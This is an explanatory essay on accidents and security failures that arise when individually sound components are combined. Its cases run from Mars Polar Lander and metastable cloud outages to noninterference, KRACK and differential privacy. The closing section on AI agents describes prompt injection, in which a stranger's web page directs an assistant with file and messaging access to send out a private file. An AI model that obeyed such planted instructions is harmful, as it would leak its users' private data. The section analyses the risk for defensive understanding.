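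### A main agent with helpers

Many coding products now instead have a main agent divide a task, give the pieces to subagents that work in parallel, and combine the results. The main agent therefore sees the entire task and can run the combined program before submitting it.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent on 354 tasks from five benchmarks, using three products: Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code running Kimi K3. The table gives the percentage of tasks each product solved completely, with and without subagents.

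| Benchmark | Type of task | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Fix one issue in existing code | 71 / 71 | 59 / 83 | 59 / 77 |
| RepoZero (150) | Rebuild existing code in another language | 41 / 40 | 27 / 43 | 39 / 37 |
| NL2Repo (26) | Build a library from a description | 58 / 35 | 65 / 58 | 46 / 58 |
| LoopsBench (28) | Long series of dependent tasks | 25 / 21 | 21 / 7 | 25 / 25 |

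On the fifth benchmark, ProgramBench, no product solved any task completely. Subagents helped most often on the longest tasks. On LoopsBench, the average share of tests passed also rose for all three products. The samples are small, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. Claude Code's improvement on LoopsBench amounts to four tasks. Across all tasks, the declines for Claude Code and Kimi Code were statistically significant, while the slight gain for Codex was not. Subagents also increased the text the models processed by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3 and usually made the work take longer.

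The researchers read all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and recorded 804 coordination problems. In 213 of them, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating, often overwriting finished work. In 154, the main agent started so many subagents that they exhausted the available time or other resources. In only five, subagents built related parts without agreeing how the parts would interact.

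One of those five resembles the mismatch between Spark and HDFS. While rebuilding a file-handling library, one subagent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, and another wrote tests that expected text, such as "755". This and similar mismatches caused nine failures the first time the combined code was tested, and the main agent had to reconcile them.

Part-by-part review would also miss work that no agent was assigned. This problem was more common, and Li and colleagues recorded 16 instances of it. In one run, the main agent assigned five subagents to different parts of a package but none to its core module. A reviewer could have approved all five pieces of work as assigned, yet the package failed every official test. Other agents interfered with each other through their shared environment. Two subagents used the same temporary folder for their test files, and when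 one replaced the folder's contents, the other continued testing with the wrong files.

These counts suggest that mismatched interfaces are a small share of the problems that arise when one agent coordinates the others. They are not rates of joint failure, because a run can contain several problems and some did no harm to the final program. Many runs also ended before anyone combined the parts, so a mismatch in those runs could have gone unnoticed.

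In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build entire programs. On randomly chosen tasks, using subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well.

The gain was larger on hard tasks, but much of it came from extra checking. In one task, agents had to rebuild a database tool called atlas and could run the original program to compare its behaviour with their version's. A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after passing 47% of the hidden tests, while the same model with subagents passed 77%. Adding one sentence that told the single agent to explore the original program first and check its own version against it raised its score to 75%. A single agent running the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without that sentence, and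 subagents added only two points.

Dividing the work among subagents did make the code more modular, with more files and shorter functions. In runs of up to 20 hours on three hard tasks, subagents eventually overtook a single agent at equal cost, except when the code they had divided up broke.

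## Accidents in which no part broke

Each of the failures described so far could be traced to a specific disagreement between two parts, such as over a unit of force or the name of a function. Some accidents involve no such disagreement. A part may store a signal and act on it a minute later, when it no longer applies, or two parts may each respond sensibly to a problem in a way that makes it worse for the other.

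Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable parts do not ensure it. Slides from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, also distinguish safety from reliability. A car that won't start is unreliable but hurts nobody, while a system can do exactly what its designers specified every time and still cause a disaster. Leveson and others who share this view often cite Mars Polar Lander as an example.

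### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after it lost Mars Climate Orbiter. The lander sent no data during its descent because the project had decided not to pay for descent telemetry, so any explanation of the loss is a reconstruction. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) still found "little doubt" that the descent engines had shut down too early.

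Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The computer had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. It read each sensor 100 times a second and stored "touchdown" for a leg after two positive readings in a row. It started reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, because sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on other missions. But it could not shut down the engines until the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres.

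The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the movement made the sensors briefly signal contact. In tests these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any that lasted 20 milliseconds or more were certain to produce two positive readings.

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored value | Shutdown allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legs unfold at 1,500 m | Touchdown, briefly | Touchdown | No |
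| Lander descends | No touchdown | Touchdown | No |
| Radar detects 40 m | No touchdown | Touchdown | Yes, so engines stop |

The software also checked for faulty sensors at 40 metres, but it tested only their current readings, which were normal by then. The sensors passed, so the software acted on the value stored a minute earlier. Casani's *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000) gives the resulting impact speed as about 22 metres per second, against a planned 2.4. The next lander's team fixed the problem with one line of code that resets the stored value.

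The software met its own specification but violated a system requirement, so whether it was faulty depends on which document it is judged against. The system requirements forbade use of the sensor data above 12 metres, later changed to 40. According to the JPL Special Review Board, the software specification included every other relevant requirement but left that one out. Casani, who chaired the Board, told Congress that the software "was not properly implemented", which is fair if it is judged against the system requirements.

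Engineers recorded the false signal in a leg test on 16 June 1997, two weeks before colleagues reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. The Board adds that a systems engineer who knew about the signal might have assumed that the altitude rule already dealt with it.

In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again. The team also simulated a sensor stuck in the "touchdown" position, and the software correctly ignored it. The fault was found only when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines stop.

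### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A controller acts on a process and uses feedback from it to build a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. A control algorithm then uses that model to choose the next action. A thermostat is a simple controller whose feedback is the room temperature. People and organisations can also be controllers, and a manager or regulator can control other controllers. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, for instance because the process model is wrong, and this can occur even if every component works.

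STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the model to a design before an accident happens. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps, which look like this for the lander:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to them. The loss is a destroyed lander, and one hazard is reaching the ground too fast.
2. Draw the control structure. The flight computer commands the engines, and the leg sensors and radar supply feedback.
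3. Identify unsafe control actions. An analyst asks of each command whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Shutting down the engines in the air makes the lander fall, while shutting them down late, or not at all, after touchdown may tip it over.
4. Identify loss scenarios, the ways each unsafe action could come about. Here the analyst asks how the computer could register a touchdown while the lander is still in the air.

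In a later version of the slides, Thomas (2024) answers that last question with the vibration of the unfolding legs. Reaching this answer doesn't require assuming that a part has broken. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), by contrast, lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences, so a sensor that behaves normally may never appear on the list.

The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds more causes than traditional methods do, including many that involve no failure. The claim comes from the method's supporters, and the lander's history complicates it. After the orbiter was lost, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to examine the lander's descent. They used a fault tree, a traditional method that starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its possible causes, and their tree included a premature touchdown signal. But Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, gave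 them a description of the software and its tests that left them unconcerned.

The experts had thought of the hazard and then accepted a wrong answer about the code. STPA would have led them to ask how the false touchdown could arise, but they might have received the same wrong answer unless someone who knew about the sensor signal had talked to someone who knew about the stored value. Thomas also had the advantage of knowing how the mission ended. Even counting the hazards each method finds would need care, since one analyst may list as five hazards what another lists as one.

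### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to intervene.

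The lander had both. The sensors, the early readings and the altitude rule interacted in a way nobody had foreseen, and after the engines stopped at 40 metres the lander would have hit the ground in little more than two seconds. Perrow also warned that safety measures can add new interactions. The lander took its early readings as a precaution against sudden changes in processor load, and without them the computer would not have recorded the false signal.

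Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied what became known as high-reliability organisations, which operate dangerous systems, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, with very few serious accidents. They attributed these records to constant training, people checking each other's work, and letting whoever knows most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. Mars Polar Lander's team fell short of that ideal. The Board found that many developers worked 60 hours a week and that many key technical areas had only one person each.

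Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticised both schools in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) for confusing reliability with safety. They also objected that Perrow focused on redundancy, or spare parts in case one fails, when judging what engineers can do. Redundancy does not help when nothing has failed, as with Ariane 5's two guidance units. On the lander it made things worse, because a false signal from any one of the three legs could stop the engines. Engineers can instead design systems with fewer interactions and more slack.

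The lander supports Leveson in that one line of code removed the danger, but the engineers wrote that line only after someone had found the interaction by chance, which supports Perrow. Leveson and Perrow disagree about how many such interactions a careful team can find in advance, and one accident can't settle that.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some failures of large computer services depend even more clearly on a loop. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes failures in which a temporary problem overloads a system, which then keeps itself overloaded after the problem has gone.

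Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. The programs that send the requests wait one second for an answer and, if none comes, try once more. Then a fault halves the service's capacity for a minute.

| Phase | New requests per second | Retries per second | Total | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 700 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| During the slowdown | 700 | Up to 700 | Up to 1,400 | 500 |
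| After the slowdown | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 1,000 |

In the last row, capacity is back to normal, but 400 more requests arrive each second than the service can handle. Even if the queue started empty, it would hold 4,000 requests after ten seconds, and a new request would wait four seconds. Its client will have given up by then, so the service uses all its capacity on answers that no client is waiting for. Every client keeps retrying because it gets no answer in time, and these retries cause the delay.

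Each part of this arrangement makes sense alone. The service handles its rated load. The retry rule helps on an ordinary day, since if 1% of requests fail at random, one retry cuts the failure rate to 0.01%. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that a team watching only its everyday error rate may conclude that more retries improve a system, when they can also turn a small outage into a storm of retries.

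Huang and colleagues give a formula for the load below which a system will always recover. In a case like this, it is the normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries can multiply the load, or 1,000/2 = 500 requests a second. Between 500 and 1,000, the outcome depends on how long the slowdown lasts. At 700, the model predicts recovery if the slowdown ends before retries have raised the load by 43% (1,000/700 ≈ 1.43). With two retries, the always-safe load falls to about 333 requests a second, and with unlimited retries no load is safe.

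Operators often run systems above the safe load on purpose, because staying below it would leave half the machines idle. Checking whether a system is above that load takes a single division, but it requires the clients' retry rule, the service's capacity and the traffic, and different teams may know each of these. Someone who reviewed only the service or only the client would not have all three.

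Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports for metastable failures. Huang (2022) says in a talk that they searched more than 600 reports. They found 21 failures and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 public cases. The paper's text lists 11 such cases, and its table of incidents marks a twelfth. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable.

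Like Tang and colleagues' count of cloud incidents, these figures are based on public reports and the researchers' judgment, so they don't show how common such failures are among all outages. The parts were also not always sound, since about 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as bad configurations. An ordinary fault can start a metastable failure, but fixing that fault does not end it. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

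Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that this account describes symptoms, and argue that the cause is a cycle among parts that each tend towards stability alone but destabilize one another when combined. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step, with a normal load of 30 and clients that retried every four steps. The system recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 per step.

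The researchers report that giving new requests priority over retries, or making clients wait longer after each failed attempt, can prevent this without turning any clients away. They also describe an incident that a definition based on overload would miss, in which the number of active servers at a gaming company kept swinging up and down.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage in AWS's largest region lasted about 15 hours and disrupted thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes several failures in a row, and only part of the outage fits the metastable pattern.

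It began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner writes plans that say which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply these plans to DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. That night, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, started to apply it, and ran into unusual delays.
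2. The Planner wrote many newer plans. Enactor B applied the latest one and began to delete old plans.
3. A, relying on its earlier check, replaced B's plan with its own, which was now out of date.
4. B deleted A's plan because it was old, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

AWS calls this a latent defect, and the Enactor's design is arguably at fault because its check could go out of date before the Enactor finished. But a test of a single Enactor would not have exposed the problem. The deletion left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, and staff had to repair them by hand. This stage wasn't a metastable failure, since no overload sustained it.

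The next stage of the outage does fit this category. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, uses a program to manage its physical servers. The program holds a lease on each server, which is a record of control that it must renew regularly. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 in the morning, the manager tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out before they could finish. It put the failed attempts back in the queue, which added to the work. AWS describes this state as "congestive collapse". It lasted until engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines. All leases were back by 5:28, about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

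Later that morning, a system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, made an error much like the lander's. It tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, wrongly classed working equipment as unhealthy, and took it out of service. The equipment passed the next check and returned to service, and this repeated switching overloaded the checking system. Engineers stopped the loss of capacity by turning off the automatic response to failed checks. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way and add tests of how EC2's lease manager recovers.

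## Security guarantees that are lost when systems are combined

The accidents and outages described so far show that sound parts can fail together, but no single case can show whether a more careful reviewer would have found the danger inside one part. Researchers have settled this question by proof for some exact definitions of security. They built two systems that each satisfy the definition and proved that the connected system violates it.

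Security is prone to this problem because attackers can use more than one part of a system. Someone who learns nothing from either of two systems alone may learn a secret by comparing them.

### Secret inputs and public outputs

Some computers handle both secret and public information and have users who may see only the public part. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security for these systems called noninterference, which requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes the test. If the secret inputs are deleted from any sequence of inputs and the system is run again, the public outputs must stay the same.

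UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) applies the test to a machine that stores one secret bit and one public bit. Each command either flips a bit or leaves it alone. Of the two users, Heidi and Lucy, only Heidi may see secrets. In one version, every command acts on both bits. The public bit starts at 1, then Heidi leaves the bits alone, Lucy flips them, and Heidi flips them. Lucy sees 1, 0, 1. Without Heidi's commands, Lucy would see only 0, so Heidi has interfered. In a second version, each user's commands change and display only that user's own bit, and Lucy sees 0 with or without Heidi's commands.

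Nobody can try every sequence of commands on a real machine, but a result called the unwinding theorem makes that unnecessary. It is enough to show that:

- what a command displays depends only on information its user may see,
- a command that should not affect a user leaves that user's view unchanged, and
- two states that look the same to a user still look the same after any command.

If every command meets these conditions, the design satisfies noninterference for every sequence of commands. A reviewer can therefore check this property one command at a time, as long as the commands all belong to one machine. UC Davis warns that the theorem applies only to the design, not to the implementation or the way people operate the system.

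### Two secure machines that leak when connected

Noninterference in this form applies only to systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs, but many real systems also depend on chance or timing. For these, Brackin and colleagues describe a broader definition, deducibility security, which requires that whatever a public user sees be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) examined whether such properties survive when systems are connected. Brackin and colleagues, who included McCullough, give an example in which deducibility security is lost.

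Machine P receives secret messages and also sends them at unpredictable moments. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", followed by "odd" or "even", depending on the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. Someone who sees "odd" learns nothing about what P received, because P may have received one message and sent none, or received none and sent one.

Machine Q works the same way, except that it waits to be told "stop". Q is secure for the same reason as P.

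Now suppose P and Q are connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other, and P's "stop" tells Q when to finish. Both machines then count every message that passes between them, say three.

| Secret inputs from outside | P counts | Q counts | Public announcements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3 | odd, odd |
| One, to P | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | even, odd |

In general, if P receives a inputs from outside, Q receives b, and m messages pass between them, P counts a + m and Q counts b + m. The counts add up to a + b + 2m, and 2m is even, so the announcements differ exactly when a + b is odd. A public user who hears two different announcements knows that somebody entered a secret input. The random number m hides the inputs from a user who hears only one machine, but it cancels out when the user compares the two.

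This example leaks a single bit, and the machines have no practical use. But Brackin and colleagues say it isn't hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. UC Davis also gives an example whose parts look more like ordinary software. Two senders satisfy noninterference because they handle only public information. A reader receives secret bits, but it also satisfies noninterference because it has no outputs.

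Each sender has a queue to the reader that holds one message, and a sender must wait when its queue is full. In each cycle, both senders try to queue two messages and then write a public bit, which is always 0 for the first sender and 1 for the second. If the reader gets a secret 0, it takes the message from the first sender's queue. The first sender can then queue its second message and write 0 while the second sender is still waiting. If the secret bit is 1, the reader takes the message from the second sender's queue instead, and the public bit is 1. The reader has made the secret public without sending anything. A full queue is in effect an input to the sender, but the separate analyses did not count it as one.

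### Definitions that survive

McCullough and colleagues looked for a stricter definition that would still hold when systems were connected. They noticed that Q responds differently to "stop" if a secret message arrives just before it. A property called restrictiveness requires a system to respond to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came immediately before. It also requires the system to accept any input at any time, which a full queue does not. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) reports that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same.

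Security definitions that still hold when systems are connected can also reject harmless systems. UC Davis describes one, strong noninterference, that permits secret outputs only in response to secret inputs. It therefore rejects a system that copies public inputs into a secret log, even though a public user learns nothing secret from it.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) avoided that problem in *A General Theory of Security Properties*. They defined what they call the perfect security property, and proved that no weaker property stops all information from flowing from secret to public users and that the property still holds when systems that have it are connected. Machine P lacks this property. It can stop and announce "odd" after receiving one secret message, but not if it has neither received nor sent any, so "odd" reveals that something secret happened. Deducibility security allowed this because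 it protects only secret inputs, not the messages that P sends, which became inputs once Q was attached.

This partly supports the sceptic's claim that every joint failure is a fault in some part's specification. With the right definition, a reviewer could have rejected P without knowing about Q. But researchers took years to find such definitions, and their proofs rest on assumptions. Both restrictiveness and the perfect security property assume that a system always accepts inputs. These definitions also cover only which secrets are possible given what a user sees, not how likely each one is, so a system could satisfy them and still let a user make a very good guess at a secret.

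Whether a security property survives also depends on how the systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when there is no feedback, meaning that one system sends to another and nothing comes back. With feedback, designers need a special method of connection. McLean (1994) found in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* that several security properties survive one-way connections but not, in general, loops. The example of P and Q fits this pattern, because Q's random messages would still mask its announcement if Q sent them somewhere other than P. So a reviewer's approval of Q may be valid for some ways of connecting it but not for others.

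### Why a single run cannot show a leak

Most of the specifications in earlier sections apply to one run of a program at a time. If a lookup returns 100 when the database holds 80, that run alone proves the price service is wrong. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this kind of requirement a trace property. A trace is a record of one run, and a system satisfies a trace property if every run is acceptable.

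Noninterference is different because a single run can't show whether a system violates it. Suppose a system takes in a secret bit of 1 and publishes a 1. It might be publishing the secret, or it might be publishing the result of a coin toss that happened to match. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the system might have published instead.

| Secret bit | Published bit | Coin toss | Copy |
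| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 0 | Possible | Impossible |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

Every run of the copying system, which reveals everything, is also a possible run of the coin-tossing system, which reveals nothing. Any test that examines runs one at a time and accepts the coin-tossing system must therefore accept the copying system too. McLean used this kind of argument to show that a family of security properties are not properties of single runs. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on the complete set of runs hyperproperties. Some have nothing to do with secrecy. For example, a guarantee about average response time is a hyperproperty because a single slow response doesn't determine whether the guarantee is met.

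This explains how ordinary development can destroy secrecy. A programmer who replaces a random choice with a fixed one normally does no harm, because the program still does only what its specification allowed. But the replacement also removes possible runs, which is how the coin toss becomes a copy of the secret.

Connecting systems also removes possible runs, because the combined system can do only what is possible for all its parts at once. When P ran alone, a user who heard "odd" had to allow for any number of messages from P. Once Q makes its own announcement about the same messages, the user can rule out every number that doesn't fit, which removes the uncertainty that protected P's inputs.

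The Abadi–Lamport composition principle is a general theory of how trace properties combine. It is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, which works from what each part assumes and guarantees. McLean points out that it does not apply to these security properties. Some of them, such as restrictiveness, still hold when systems are connected, but each needs its own proof. In 2014, a research project led by Clarkson still described building secure systems from secure components as an unsolved problem (CPS-VO, *Verifcation of Hyperproperties*).

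### Two proofs and the gap between them

In 2017 a gap between two proofs affected nearly everyone who used Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, the two go through a four-step handshake to confirm that each knows the shared secret and to agree on a fresh key. A separate encryption protocol then uses that key to protect the data. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, noted that researchers had proved both that the handshake keeps the key secret and that the encryption protocol is secure. For more than a decade, nobody had found an attack on the handshake other than guessing passwords.

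*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens), which introduced the KRACK attack, showed that an attacker could nevertheless make a device reinstall a key it was already using. The encryption protocol numbers each packet of data and is secure only if no number repeats under the same key. Reinstalling the key reset the counter, so numbers repeated. Two packets with the same key and number are encrypted with the same random-looking mask, and comparing them can cancel the mask, much as comparing P's and Q's announcements cancelled m.

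Both proofs were correct, because the handshake kept the key secret throughout the attack and the encryption proof did not cover repeated numbers. But the handshake proof did not model when a device installs the key, so it did not limit how often the device could install it. As with Spark and HDFS, one part guaranteed less than the other required. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to check how the device moves from the handshake to encryption, a step that neither proof covered.

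Vanhoef and Piessens attribute the problem to flaws in design or implementation, so one can also call it an ordinary omission from the Wi-Fi standard. Either way, a proof that covers the combined parts can close the gap. Researchers have since modelled the handshake together with the reuse of packet numbers. Their model reproduces the attacks without the countermeasures, and they proved that certain countermeasures suggested by Vanhoef and Piessens are enough to keep the keys secret.

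### Protocols designed to clash

The Wi-Fi protocols were meant to work together, but a protocol can also be designed to undermine another. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) considers this case. The new protocol uses the same keys as its target and may be very strong on its own. But an answer that a user gives honestly in one protocol may, for example, be valid in the other. Such an attack exists for any cryptographic protocol, provided that the two protocols share some secret information. Reviewing the target alone cannot rule out the attack, because the target has no fault. Reviewers of the new protocol may also find nothing unless they know where else people use its keys. A simple defence is to give every protocol its own keys, which is a rule about the whole collection of protocols rather than any one of them.

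### Security in any surroundings

Cryptographers responded by defining security to account for the other systems running alongside a protocol. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2000) introduced a framework in which a protocol must stay secure whatever else is running.

1. Describe the task as it would go if a perfectly trustworthy third party did it. In a sealed-bid auction, this party would collect the bids in private and announce only the winner.
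2. Imagine an "environment" that stands for everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and their users. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can work with the attacker throughout.
3. Call the protocol secure if no environment can tell whether it is dealing with the real protocol or with the trustworthy party. For every attack on the real protocol, there must be a simulated attack on the ideal version that looks the same from outside.

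The guarantee carries over to larger systems because a larger system is itself an environment. Suppose somebody proves that an online market is secure if a trustworthy party runs its auctions, and then replaces that party with the real auction protocol. If the replacement made a noticeable difference, the market would be an environment that can tell the two apart, which the proof about the auction rules out. A reviewer of the market can therefore rely on the short ideal description of the auction and ignore how the protocol works. In a later version of the paper, Canetti claims that protocols in this framework keep their security "in any context".

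The drawback is that many useful tasks become impossible without outside help. One example is a commitment, the digital equivalent of sealing a bid in an envelope and opening it later. The simulated attack has to work out a dishonest bidder's sealed bid so that it can pass the bid to the trustworthy party. If it could do this using only ordinary powers, a dishonest auctioneer could use the same method to read an honest bidder's sealed bid. A commitment that keeps bids secret therefore can't be simulated without outside help.

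Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002), in *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, got around this with a common reference string, which is random data that all parties see and trust to have been generated honestly. In the proof, the simulator chooses the string and can hide a kind of master key in it, an advantage the real participants don't have. Using the string and standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, they showed how several parties can jointly compute almost anything securely. But the parties must trust whoever generated the string, because the guarantee is void if that person kept the master key. Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *New Notions of Security*, removed the need for trusted setup by changing the definition of security.

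Even a proof of this kind covers only what its model includes. If a model of the Wi-Fi handshake left out key installation, using a stronger security definition would not have fixed the omission. The basic theorem also assumes that separate protocols share no secret data, so it doesn't cover the key reuse that Kelsey and colleagues warned about.

### A guarantee that weakens by a known amount

Differential privacy provides a way to measure how much protection is lost when parts are combined. An organisation that publishes statistics about people, such as the number of patients in a hospital with a certain disease, adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any one person. Adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit. With ε = 0.1 that factor is about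 1.105, so including a particular person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Suppose the organisation answers 100 such questions about the same people, each with ε = 0.1. In the worst case the factors multiply to (e^0.1)^100 = e^10, or about 22,000, so the epsilons add up to 10. Smith (2025) notes in *Lecture 10* that this sum is the best general bound if the guarantee must hold without exception.

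A small allowance for exceptions, called delta (δ), gives a much better bound. With δ = 0.00001, the probability of a result may exceed the limit set by ε, but by no more than 0.00001. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, set out the advanced composition theorem. For k queries that each satisfy ε exactly, the total is:

```
total ε = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1)

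        = 0.1·√(200 × 11.51) + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1052
        = 4.80 + 1.05
        = 5.85
```

The worst-case factor falls from about 22,000 to about 350 because the noise is random. One answer may make it look slightly more likely that a certain person is in the data, and the next slightly less likely, so the evidence partly cancels out. The first term measures how far the sum of these small random steps is likely to drift, which grows with the square root of the number of queries. The second term adds up the small amount that each answer reveals on average, so it grows in proportion to the number of queries.

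| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced theorem (δ = 0.00001) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

At these settings, simple addition gives the lower total for fewer than 29 queries. Both bounds are valid, so an organisation can use whichever is smaller. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath later worked out the exact rate at which privacy degrades in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2015), and it is somewhat slower than the advanced theorem implies.

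A total of 5.85 is still weak protection. An organisation that wants a total of 1 has to add more noise to each answer. If one person can change each answer by at most 1, as in a count of patients, *Composition Basics* gives the standard deviation of the noise under simple addition as √2·k/ε, where k is the number of queries and ε is now the total. That makes about 1.4 patients for a single query and about 141 for each of 100 queries, which would hide the count of a rare disease in a small hospital.

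In return, nobody has to study how the queries interact. The theorem holds even if an analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, and a reviewer of one query needs to check only its epsilon and that its noise is fresh. Reusing noise brings back the problem of P and Q, because subtracting two answers with the same noise reveals the exact difference between the true values. Somebody also has to keep a running total of epsilon across all queries. If two departments of the hospital each publish statistics about the same patients with a total epsilon of 1, each stays within its own limit, but the patients have only the protection of a total epsilon of 2.

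## AI agents, tools and settings that were each checked separately

A hospital that tracks epsilon can add it up across departments, but people who approve the parts of an AI agent usually have only separate yes-or-no decisions.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called the harness, that determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into memory, which carries facts from one task to the next; prompts and skills, which are instructions and reusable procedures; and tools, such as a file reader or an email program. Permissions limit what the tools may do. An agent may also exchange messages with other agents.

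The parts of an AI agent system come from different sources at different times. One company trains and tests the model, another may write a tool, an administrator grants access to a folder, and the agent may add to its memory months later. So people tend to approve each part when it arrives.

Suppose a company's AI assistant is allowed to read private files, read web pages and send messages. Each permission is reasonable on its own. But a language model can treat text on a web page as instructions from its user, so a stranger could publish a page with instructions to send out a private file. This is called prompt injection.

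| Private files | Web pages | Sending messages | Could a stranger get a private file? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | No, the assistant can't send it |
| Yes | No | Yes | No, the stranger can't instruct the assistant |
| No | Yes | Yes | No, the assistant has no private file |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even if each tool does only what its description says, as assumed in the table, someone who checked every permission and every pair of permissions would find no way for a stranger to get the file. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown how combining untrusted content with powerful tools makes prompt injection more damaging.

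### A forbidden result that needs two capabilities

Spera (2026) turns this kind of example into a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A capability is anything a system can do, and rules define which capabilities together produce new ones. The set of everything an agent can reach starts with the capabilities it has and grows by repeatedly applying every rule whose inputs are all in the set, until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if the final set contains nothing forbidden.

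The proof needs only one rule, which says that capabilities u₁ and u₂ together produce the forbidden result f.

- Agent A has only u₁. The rule also needs u₂, so A can reach {u₁} and is safe.
- Agent B has only u₂. The rule also needs u₁, so B can reach {u₂} and is safe.
- Together they have both, so the rule applies and they can reach {u₁, u₂, f}.

If u₁ is reading private files and u₂ is sending messages to outsiders, f could be a leak.

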